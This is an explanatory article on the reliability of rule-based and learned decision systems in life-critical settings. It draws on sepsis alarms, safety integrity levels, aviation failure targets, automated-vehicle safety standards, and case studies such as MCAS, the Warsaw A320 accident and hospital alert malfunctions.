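# Can rule-based and learned decision systems be made reliable enough for life-critical use?

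## What are rule-based and learned decision systems, and when is a use life-critical?

A decision system is a machine that takes in readings about the world and chooses or recommends an action without a person working through each choice. Engineers build these systems in two main ways. In a rule-based system, people write down conditions and assign an action to each, and the machine takes the action whose condition is met. In a learned system, developers collect past examples and use a fitting procedure to determine how the readings should affect the decision. The result is usually a neural network, a mathematical function that may contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

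A use is life-critical when a wrong or missing decision can directly cause death or serious injury. The word "directly" is needed because almost any machine can contribute to a death through a long enough chain of events. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) focuses instead on cases where a single wrong decision is likely to hurt someone. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, uses the wider term "safety-critical", which also covers damage to property and the environment. The report's examples include flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and radiotherapy machines.

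### One alarm, built twice

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports that severe forms kill 18 to 40 per cent of patients in the short term. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline (2026) recommends giving antimicrobial drugs, ideally within an hour of recognising septic shock or probable sepsis, though it rates the evidence for the one-hour target as very low certainty. Hospitals therefore want an alarm that identifies these patients early.

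A rule-based alarm could consist of three lines:

- If the temperature is under 36 °C, raise the alarm.
- If the pulse is over 130 beats per minute, raise the alarm.
- If the systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) is 90 mmHg or less, raise the alarm.

These thresholds come from a 2016 guideline by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. *Derivation and internal validation of the screening to enhance prehospital identification* (Smyth, Gallacher and colleagues, 2019) reprints them. The three lines are a shortened version of NICE's list, which applies to people who have an infection. Anyone can read them and predict what the alarm will do for a given patient.

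Smyth and colleagues themselves built the other kind. They took the records of 16,063 patients whom ambulances had carried to a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent. Of these, 593 had an infection and met NICE's criteria for high risk on arrival. The researchers then applied logistic regression, a method that looks for the numbers that make predicted risk agree best with what happened to the past patients:

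log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a patient is at high risk. Each x is 1 if a reading falls in a certain band and 0 otherwise, and each b is a weight that the procedure estimates from the records. A temperature above 39.5 °C has a weight of 1.71, which multiplies the odds of high risk by about 5.5. The researchers rounded the weights to whole points so that paramedics could add them up at the roadside.

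| Reading | Written rule: alarm if | Learned score: points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | under 36 | 37.5 to 39.5: 1; above 39.5: 2; otherwise 0 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | over 130 | 101 to 140: 1; 141 to 160: 2; otherwise 0 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 90 or less | 60 to 99: 1; over 160: −1; otherwise 0 |

The full score also counts age, breathing rate, blood oxygen, consciousness and skin colour, up to a maximum of 11.

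The two alarms can give opposite results for the same patient. A 72-year-old with a temperature of 39.8 °C, a pulse of 125 and a systolic pressure of 95 triggers none of the three rules. The learned score gives this patient four points for these readings and a fifth for being over 60, which is enough for an alarm even at the stricter of the two cutoffs that Smyth and colleagues discuss. A 50-year-old at 35.5 °C with an ordinary pulse and pressure sets off the rule-based alarm but gets no points on the learned score for these readings.

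Oddly, the table also gives two points for a pulse of 150 but none for a pulse of 170. The estimate for pulses above 160 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, probably because few patients in the records had such a pulse. Nobody decided that a pulse that fast doesn't matter. A systolic pressure below 60 earns no points for the same reason, though the written rule would catch it immediately. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the general difference, which is that a learned component's behaviour is essentially determined by data and a conventional component's by instructions.

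### Missed cases and false alarms

An alarm can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. When the alarm is based on a risk score, raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Smyth and colleagues tested their sepsis score on 6,882 patients whose records they had not used to fit it, 254 of whom were at high risk. At a cutoff of three points or more, the score missed 52 of the 254 and raised 433 false alarms. At five or more, it missed 159 and raised 100. Both false-alarm counts exclude patients with no infection. They recommended five, but accepted that many ambulance services would rather miss fewer patients. No calculation can settle that choice, because it depends on how much unnecessary work a service will accept to find one more septic patient.

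Brown and colleagues ran a learned alarm and a rule-based alarm for sepsis on the same patients. They fitted the learned score to 132,748 past emergency visits, 549 of them with severe sepsis or septic shock, and then tested it over fifteen months at a Utah hospital that saw 352 such cases. The learned score caught 76.4 per cent of those cases, while a rule built from standard thresholds for inflammation caught 21.6 per cent.

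The rule also raised fewer than one false alarm a day, against nearly ten for the score, and a looser rule would have caught more cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis* evaluates another hospital's rule-based alarm, which caught 93 per cent of severe cases, but only about one in five of its alarms was true. A fairer comparison in the Utah data holds the rate of false alarms equal. The hospital's triage nurses, using a screening prompt, caught 54 per cent of cases, and the learned score would have caught 70 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. So the learned score did have an advantage there, though a smaller one than the first pair of figures suggests. The tools that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends for screening hospital patients are still sets of thresholds and points that a nurse can work out by hand.

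### From reading to action

Learning may account for only a small part of how a decision system gets from input to action. In the Utah hospital, staff entered temperature, pulse and other readings into the patient's record as usual, and software copied these to a separate computer. An hour after the patient arrived, that computer calculated a probability of sepsis by comparing the readings with those typical of septic and of other patients. If the probability reached 0.05, the system sent a page and an email to the nurse in charge. The probability calculation was learned from data, but people set the cutoff and wrote the rule for paging the nurse.

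Most deployed systems are mixtures of this sort. In many automated cars, a neural network identifies vehicles, lanes and pedestrians in camera images, and conventional software then plans the route and controls the brakes. Fridman and colleagues contrast this modular design with "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns images directly into steering commands. A mixed system can have the weaknesses of both parts. For example, a correct rule about braking for pedestrians doesn't help if the network fails to detect the pedestrian.

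### Naming what goes wrong

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault leads to an error and an error leads to a failure. If a programmer types 180 instead of 130 in the pulse rule, that is a fault, and it can sit in the software for months without consequence. Then a septic patient arrives with a pulse of 150 and no other warning sign, and the system records "no alarm condition". This wrong internal state is an error. It becomes a failure when it affects the system's output and no page reaches the nurse. Delseny and colleagues point out that "error" has a different meaning in machine learning, roughly the gap between a model's output and the right answer. Phrases such as "error rate" and "learning from errors" follow this looser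 usage.

To call something a failure one needs a statement of what should have happened. This is the specification, the written account of what a system must do. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, trace failures to two sources: the system departs from its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Two kinds of checking correspond to these. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification, and it would catch the mistyped 180. Validation asks whether the specification is right. An alarm with 130 correctly typed passes verification, yet it may still miss many septic patients whose hearts beat at 120, and no amount of checking the code against the document will bring that to light. (Medical papers also use "validation" for a trial of a score on patients who played no part in the fitting, which is a different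 thing.)

The specification for a learned system is often a rate. The clinicians in Utah asked for an alarm that would find 80 per cent of septic patients with fewer than 15 false alarms a day. The alarm they deployed met the false-alarm limit but found slightly fewer than 80 per cent. Such a specification is easy to test, but it leaves open which 20 per cent of septic patients the alarm may miss. Validation would also have to establish which patients the figure covers. Brown and colleagues counted only patients who went from the emergency department to intensive care, so even an alarm that met both targets might do badly with septic patients on ordinary wards.

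A specification also holds only within an operating domain, the conditions the system was designed and approved for. For a driverless car, this might be dry motorways in daylight. For a sepsis alarm, it includes the kind of patient. NICE's moderate-risk band for pulse starts at 100 beats per minute in pregnant women and 91 in other adults, so an alarm that ignores this difference is poorly suited to pregnant patients.

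### Three things called "learning from errors"

Arguments about whether life-critical systems may learn from their errors often go astray because the phrase covers three different activities.

In online learning, a system changes its own decision procedure while in use. A sepsis alarm that learned this way would adjust its weights after every patient, so the alarm in use would differ from the one the hospital tested.

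In offline retraining, developers gather new data, including cases the system got wrong, then fit a new version, check it and release it. Fridman and colleagues mention that Tesla asks owners to share driving data for training its models. Collecting this data does not require any car to alter its own software on the road.

An organisation can also learn from accidents and disappointments without machine learning. Before its learned alarm, the Utah hospital group had tried a rule-based tool whose performance it had overestimated, and an early version of the nurses' screening prompt had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. When specifying and testing the next system, the team therefore agreed targets with clinicians in advance and reviewed individual cases with them before choosing a cutoff.

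Most deployed systems that their makers describe as "self-learning" learn only during development, then stay fixed after release until somebody installs a new version. This is a description of common practice, not the result of a survey. In their work on certification, Delseny and colleagues, a group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, also considered only systems whose learning ends before they enter service, because that seemed to them a reasonable first step.

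### Advising a person and acting alone

The Utah alarm only advised, by paging a nurse who decided what to do. The rule-based alarm in *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* went a little further by also opening a standard set of treatment orders, but it still prompted the clinician to confirm an infection. An automatic emergency brake acts alone because there is no time to ask the driver. The standard scale for automated driving describes levels between these extremes. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the driver may do other things but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within its operating domain.

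The consequences of a mistake depend on where the system falls along this range. When a system that only advises misses a case, a person may still notice it. In Utah, the nurses' screening caught 22 septic patients whom the learned alarm missed, and the alarm caught 100 whom the screening missed. Both missed 61 of the 352 septic patients.

Advice also helps only if someone follows it. Clinicians in Utah tended to reject alarms based on vital signs without laboratory results, so the team moved the alarm from 60 minutes after arrival to 90. Accuracy barely changed, but clinicians trusted the alarm substantially more. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review from 2020, found that no high-quality study had yet shown such alerts to reduce deaths. A system that acts alone does not need anyone to accept its advice, but it also has no one to stop a wrong decision before it harms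 someone.

Every rule-based or learned system carries some risk, so "reliable enough" has to mean a level of risk that society will tolerate, and someone must specify how many missed cases and false alarms that level allows. Meeting that level requires understanding how errors arise, which differs between a threshold that a person set and a weight learned from past records. The hardest part may be finding the errors before they affect a patient or passenger.

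## How few errors can a life-critical system be allowed?

Safety engineers approach this question through risk, which in its simplest form is how often a harm happens multiplied by how severe it is. A fault that kills one person every ten years and a fault that kills a hundred people every thousand years both have a risk of 0.1 deaths a year.

Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society accepts in a particular setting, and a system counts as safe when its risk stays below that level. The National Academies point out that people tolerate different levels of risk from the same aircraft in commercial and military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted more danger than anyone would accept from flying now. If a regulator tolerates too much risk, people die in accidents that better engineering would have prevented. People can also die if the regulator tolerates too little risk and keeps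 out a machine that would have done better than what people use now.

### Numerical targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a job that a system does to prevent or limit a particular harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, illustrates the scale with a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years if nothing guarded against it (IEC, 2022). A safety function that makes such deaths 80 times rarer lengthens the interval to about 800 years. That reduction falls in level 1, which covers reductions of between 10 and 100 times, and each higher level multiplies this range by ten.

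A function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, gets a target per demand, a demand being an occasion that calls for it. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. A function that acts more often than that, or continuously, gets a target per hour. The software company itemis lists both sets of figures:

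| Level | Acts rarely: chance of failure per demand | Acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. HSE does not accept claims of a lower rate.

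The level applies to the whole safety function, including any person it relies on. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial plant will fail to take the right action on about one demand in ten, and at best on one in a hundred. So if an alarm fails only once in 10,000 demands but relies on an operator to respond, the combination still fails on about one demand in ten. This seriously limits how reliable a system that only advises can be, however good its software.

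In aviation the well-known target is also one in a billion hours, but people often misread it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, applies the figure to each separate "failure condition" that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An aircraft has many such conditions. The guidance also explains where the number came from. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per ten million hours. Checking that all possible catastrophes together stayed under this limit proved impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share:

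10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The billion-hour figure therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the figure on paper is also not enough. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is, and if experience shows that a failure can occur, the FAA does not accept a calculation to the contrary. The FAA has kept the numbers unchanged because aircraft designed under the combined rules have had an acceptable safety record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies estimate that at that rate a person could fly once a day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

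The limits get stricter quickly as the harm gets worse. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a failure that causes physical distress and perhaps injuries, and about 10⁻⁷ for one that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the crew.

### From hours to single decisions

The National Academies compare these targets with image recognition. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, researchers regard an error rate of 5 per cent as excellent, while critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". (It writes the stricter figure as 99.99999999 per cent, which has one nine too many for 10⁻⁹.)

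The gap is real, but the 5 per cent error rate is per image and the 10⁻⁹ in safety standards is per hour. An ImageNet error may also be mistaking one breed of dog for another, which makes no difference when a car has to brake for either. A fair comparison requires converting one unit into the other and then identifying which errors are dangerous.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, do the conversion for conventional software. Suppose that a system makes n decisions on a journey, that each has the same probability p of being wrong, and that a single wrong decision counts as a failure of the whole system. The probability of at least one failure is then

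P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is very close to n × p when p is tiny. A system that takes ten decisions a second for ten hours takes 360,000 of them. If P may be no more than 10⁻⁹ for the whole journey, then

p ≈ 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵

or one wrong decision in about 360 trillion, a rate that no feasible amount of testing could confirm. The NASA researchers chose a demanding version of the target, since 10⁻⁹ over ten hours is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hourly version allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. On either version, an image classifier with a 5 per cent error rate has no hope. At ten images a second it would make its first error after two seconds on average.

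However, this calculation is too strict for many learned systems, because it treats every wrong decision as fatal. For example, if a car's network misses a pedestrian in one camera frame but detects her in the next, the car reacts a tenth of a second later, which is usually harmless.

Suppose the car has ten frames in which to notice the pedestrian and fails only if the network misses her in all ten. If each frame had an independent 5 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. By this calculation, even a mediocre classifier would appear reliable enough for an airliner.

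But errors in successive frames are correlated. The frames show the same person in the same dark coat under the same broken street lamp, so whatever made the network miss the person once will probably make it miss them again. If the chance of a miss is 5 per cent in the first frame and rises to 90 per cent after each miss, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2 per cent. The result depends much more on how strongly the errors are correlated than on the average error rate per frame, and a test that reports only the share of images a network gets wrong doesn't measure the correlation.

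Engineers face the same problem when they add backup systems. Two separate channels that each fail once in 100,000 flights would fail together only once in ten billion, provided that the failures are independent. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the joint rate is about one in ten million, a thousand times worse. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to examine whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli doubt that anyone can assume independence for software, even when different teams write the programs. Adding a radar to the camera is more promising than adding a second camera, because a dark coat doesn't hide its wearer from radar, but the designer still has to look for conditions in which both sensors fail.

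### Why medicine accepts more errors

A diagnostic test usually makes one decision per patient, so its error rate doesn't need converting from hours. Doctors rely on tests that are wrong for several patients in every hundred. The Utah clinicians asked for a sepsis alarm that would find 80 per cent of cases, accepting in advance that it could miss one in five. Such an alarm reduces the risk from undetected sepsis by a factor of five at most, which is too little for even the lowest integrity level on the IEC scale.

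A sepsis alarm can reasonably be allowed more misses than an aircraft system, because a patient with sepsis is already in danger, whereas an airline passenger is safe until something on the aircraft fails. A patient the alarm misses is mostly no worse off than he would have been without it, so finding four septic patients out of five can be a large improvement on what the hospital did before. This argument doesn't extend to all of medicine. A radiotherapy machine that delivers an overdose injures the patient directly, so its designers have more in common with aircraft engineers than with the makers of a screening test.

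A single error rate is also a poor way to set a target for a diagnostic test, because the two kinds of error have different costs. The ambulance score that Smyth and colleagues built for sepsis gives a real example. Scaled up to 10,000 patients, of whom 369 were at high risk, their results at two cutoffs compare as follows with an alarm that never goes off:

| Per 10,000 patients | Alarm at 3 points | Alarm at 5 points | No alarm ever |
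|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients missed | 76 | 231 | 369 |
| False alarms | 629 | 145 | 0 |
| All errors | 705 | 376 | 369 |

Total errors are a poor basis for choosing between these options, because the alarm that never goes off makes the fewest. Moving the cutoff from five points to three finds 155 more high-risk patients and raises 484 more false alarms, or about three for each extra patient found. The lower cutoff is therefore better if missing a patient is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Including false alarms among uninfected patients, which these figures omit, would raise that ratio, but many clinicians would surely still consider a missed case far worse than that number of false alarms, at least until alarms became so frequent that staff stopped responding.

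Automatic braking in cars involves the same trade-off. A system that brakes for every shadow will miss few pedestrians, but other drivers will run into the back of the car. Any target for such a system needs separate limits on how often it misses a pedestrian and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

### Rival standards of "safe enough"

An absolute target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour is useful because it doesn't depend on how badly people do the same job, and because engineers can divide it among the parts of a system. But it doesn't account for the risk of the alternative. A driverless car that falls well short of the aviation figure might still kill fewer people than the drivers it replaces. In that case, a regulator who insisted on the figure would be choosing the more dangerous option.

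British safety law often uses a different test, which requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". Above some level of risk, the regulator refuses the activity. Below that level, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. If a cheap extra sensor would halve the number of pedestrians a car fails to detect, the manufacturer has to fit it, even when the car already meets a numerical target or outperforms every human driver. The test keeps pressure on operators to improve safety, but people can disagree about what counts as a grossly disproportionate cost, and engineers can't use it to determine in advance when they can stop adding safeguards.

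The debate over automated cars has mostly been about which human driver to use as the benchmark. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, describes three options from the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies. A car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer than the average driver. The average driver is the easiest benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

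Whether an automated car is safe enough can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance, and would cause only 60 if all of them were sober and attentive. Replacing them all with an automated car that causes 80 deaths over the same distance would save 20 lives, but a careful driver who switched to it would put herself and the people around her at greater risk. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths will want the car on the road now, while someone who thinks nobody should face a higher risk so that others can face a lower one will want it to improve first.

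The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets careful and competent human drivers as its main benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as those drivers, and the roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The official online text still shows this section as not in force. In its draft principles of June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed that the vehicles need only match careful and competent drivers, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard and partly because it expected a stricter rule to delay any safety benefits. Under the draft, manufacturers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, so fewer deaths among drivers could not simply offset more among cyclists.

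A similar benchmark is due to apply internationally. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), which a UN official expected to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers will then have to show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk". According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicles will also have to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

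The phrase "careful and competent" is easy to understand but hard to measure. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce statistically meaningful results soon, crash risk varies between types of road, and collisions can be counted only after a vehicle is in use. The draft relies on behaviour that examiners can check beforehand, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. The department reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for mistakes that people make, but much less certain for mistakes that no person would make, which a list of behaviours based on good human driving could easily leave out.

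### Do people tolerate machine errors less?

British evidence suggests that people want more from an automated car than from an ordinary driver. When the Law Commissions consulted on their three options, all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the exact standard. In a later government consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one. People who answer consultations often have a stake in the outcome, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

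The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with members of the public. Participants gave the careful-and-competent standard moderate support, and were more accepting of it when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. In a separate survey by DG Cities, safety was not a priority for many respondents, but a standard above that of careful and competent drivers could increase support significantly. Messages about the car's safety features were also better at winning acceptance than messages about human error.

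All of this evidence concerns the standard people say they want in advance, and they may react differently to an actual death. A more direct test would be to describe the same crash to two groups, tell one that a person was driving and the other that a computer was, and compare how harshly they judged it. The British findings are consistent with less tolerance for machines, but they don't establish it.

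Holding machines to a stricter standard than people need not be prejudice. A driver who looks at her phone endangers the people around one car, whereas a software fault may be present in every car of an automated fleet, and all of them may fail when they meet the same conditions. Two systems with the same average death rate can therefore have quite different risks of many deaths in a single week. Shared software also lets developers who find a fault correct it across the whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

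## How do rule-based systems fail?

Developers can correct a fault across a whole fleet only after somebody notices it, and with rule-based systems that can take years. The three-line sepsis alarm, which checks temperature, pulse and blood pressure, does nothing if a patient meets none of its three conditions. Its designers may have considered such patients and judged them safe, or they may never have considered them. The thermometer may also be faulty, or the rule may have stopped working months ago. The nurse can't tell which, because no page arrives in any of these cases.

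A rule-based system usually gives no sign that a patient falls outside the cases its designers anticipated. It runs just as quickly and produces output in the same format. A nurse following a paper protocol may notice something odd about a patient that the protocol doesn't cover, but a rule-based system can detect it only if someone wrote a rule for it.

### Situations that no rule covers

Researchers learned a lot about gaps in rules from expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, to identify serious bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. In an evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, experts judged treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had written them. MYCIN's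 plans got an acceptability rating of 65 per cent, while those of five Stanford specialists got between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that MYCIN, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, he wrote, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then. Cholera kills mainly through loss of fluid, whereas MYCIN's rules were about bacteria and drugs.

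Engineers call this brittleness. As questions move away from the system's subject, its answers can suddenly go from expert to lethal between one patient and the next, without looking any different. MYCIN could list the rules behind a recommendation, but the problem here was a missing rule. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treating too, so the gap would matter far more in a system that acted without a doctor.

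An obvious safeguard, a final rule that calls a person whenever no other rule applies, would not have helped the cholera patient. A rule did apply, and it produced a sensible answer to only part of the problem.

### False facts

A rule responds to a reading, which may be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which Boeing added because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Roughly, if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the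 nose down again. It took the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed the sensor as a replacement the day before, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). Once the flaps were up, the false reading triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less fully. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

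Under US aviation guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. MCAS could still rely on one sensor because Boeing had classed its unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. This was plausible, since the crew of the previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, had switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. But the Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong for a crew dealing with several warnings at once.

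The aircraft should also have displayed a warning that its two sensors disagreed. Because of a mistake in Boeing's software, this warning worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. A second rule had therefore failed, and the pilots could not have known that a warning was missing.

Before the aircraft returned to service, US regulators required software that compares both sensors and disables MCAS when they differ too much. MCAS also now activates only once for each high reading. Both changes add rules, and they protect much better against one wrong sensor than against two sensors that are wrong in the same way.

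A false fact can also come from another computer. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin. The alert relied on an outside service to look up which drugs were antiplatelets. After somebody restarted the server, the service began to report that no drug was an antiplatelet. The alert then recommended antiplatelets for patients already taking them, and appeared 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with the approximately 24,751 times the researchers expected.

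### A correct program with the wrong specification

An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Spoilers and reverse thrust can be deadly in the wrong place. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The designers of the Airbus A320 therefore needed a rule for deciding that the aircraft had landed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

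- The spoilers could rise if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

Lufthansa flight 2904 reached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front crossed the airport. Other crews had reported sudden wind changes, so the pilot flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as his airline's manual allowed. The control tower reported wind from ahead and to the right, so he banked slightly to the right to counter it. But the wind had shifted behind the aircraft, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

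The right wheels touched the wet runway 770 metres from its start. The aircraft was banked and moving fast, so its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later. In that time the aircraft travelled another 755 metres without spoilers or reverse thrust, and the pilots could not override the lock on them. The wheel brakes depended on a separate wheel-speed condition and started working about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and the other 68 people on board survived.

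The commission calculated that the aircraft, braking at its average rate, would have needed about 310 metres more to stop. That is less than half the distance it covered during the nine-second delay, which suggests that prompt braking might have kept it on the runway. The two distances aren't directly comparable, though, because an aircraft still partly supported by its wings can't brake at full strength. The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who could have abandoned the landing and had instruments that showed the tailwind. It treated the braking logic as a contributing factor, along with information missing from the airline's manual.

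The program did what its specification required, so testers who compared the two would have passed it. The fault was in the specification, which used "both legs compressed" as a stand-in for "landed". An aircraft that comes down fast, lightly and on one side can be on the runway without both legs compressed. A pilot who lands like that on a wet runway needs the brakes more than usual. The rule was also partly circular, because spoilers help put weight on the wheels, and one of the two ways to release them required the weight to be there already.

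Loosening the rule also carries risk. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, but anything that makes the reversers easier to deploy on the ground may also make them easier to deploy in the air. A hospital faces the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms when it sets a cutoff for sepsis.

Specification errors in hospitals are usually mundane. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues) describes 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. Errors in the design of the rule caused 11 of the malfunctions. One alert was supposed to cover every type of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but the expert who specified it listed the codes for only one type, so the alert did not fire for patients on the other. Mistakes about a drug's route into the body are also common. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication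 routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine such cases, including both false alarms and missed alerts.

### When the world changes and the rule does not

A correct rule can become wrong even if nobody changes it. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid, so the Boston hospital had an alert that recommended a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

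At first this had no visible effect, because patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records and new patients would not have triggered the alert for a year. After that the number of alerts fell slowly, as some patients stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code. The fault was discovered in February 2013, when Adam Wright was demonstrating the system and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day.

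The discovery led the team to plot the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. One graph showed that a reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts law requires had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one for the child's sex and one for smoking status. Neither condition specified which values should match, so both were always false and the rule could never apply. The reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued, which may have made the missing one harder to notice.

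The researchers estimated the number of wrong alerts for the four malfunctions at the hospital by fitting a trend to the periods when each alert worked.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over 3 years | A demonstration |
| Lead test | Accidental edit to the rule | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | A graph of daily counts |
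| Antiplatelet drug | Outside service gave false answers | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Reports from users |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Reports from users |

Clinicians complained at once when the upgrade recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy, but they did not complain about alerts that failed to appear. The alert counts overstate the number of patients involved, because the same alert can appear several times for one person. Wright and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone was harmed.

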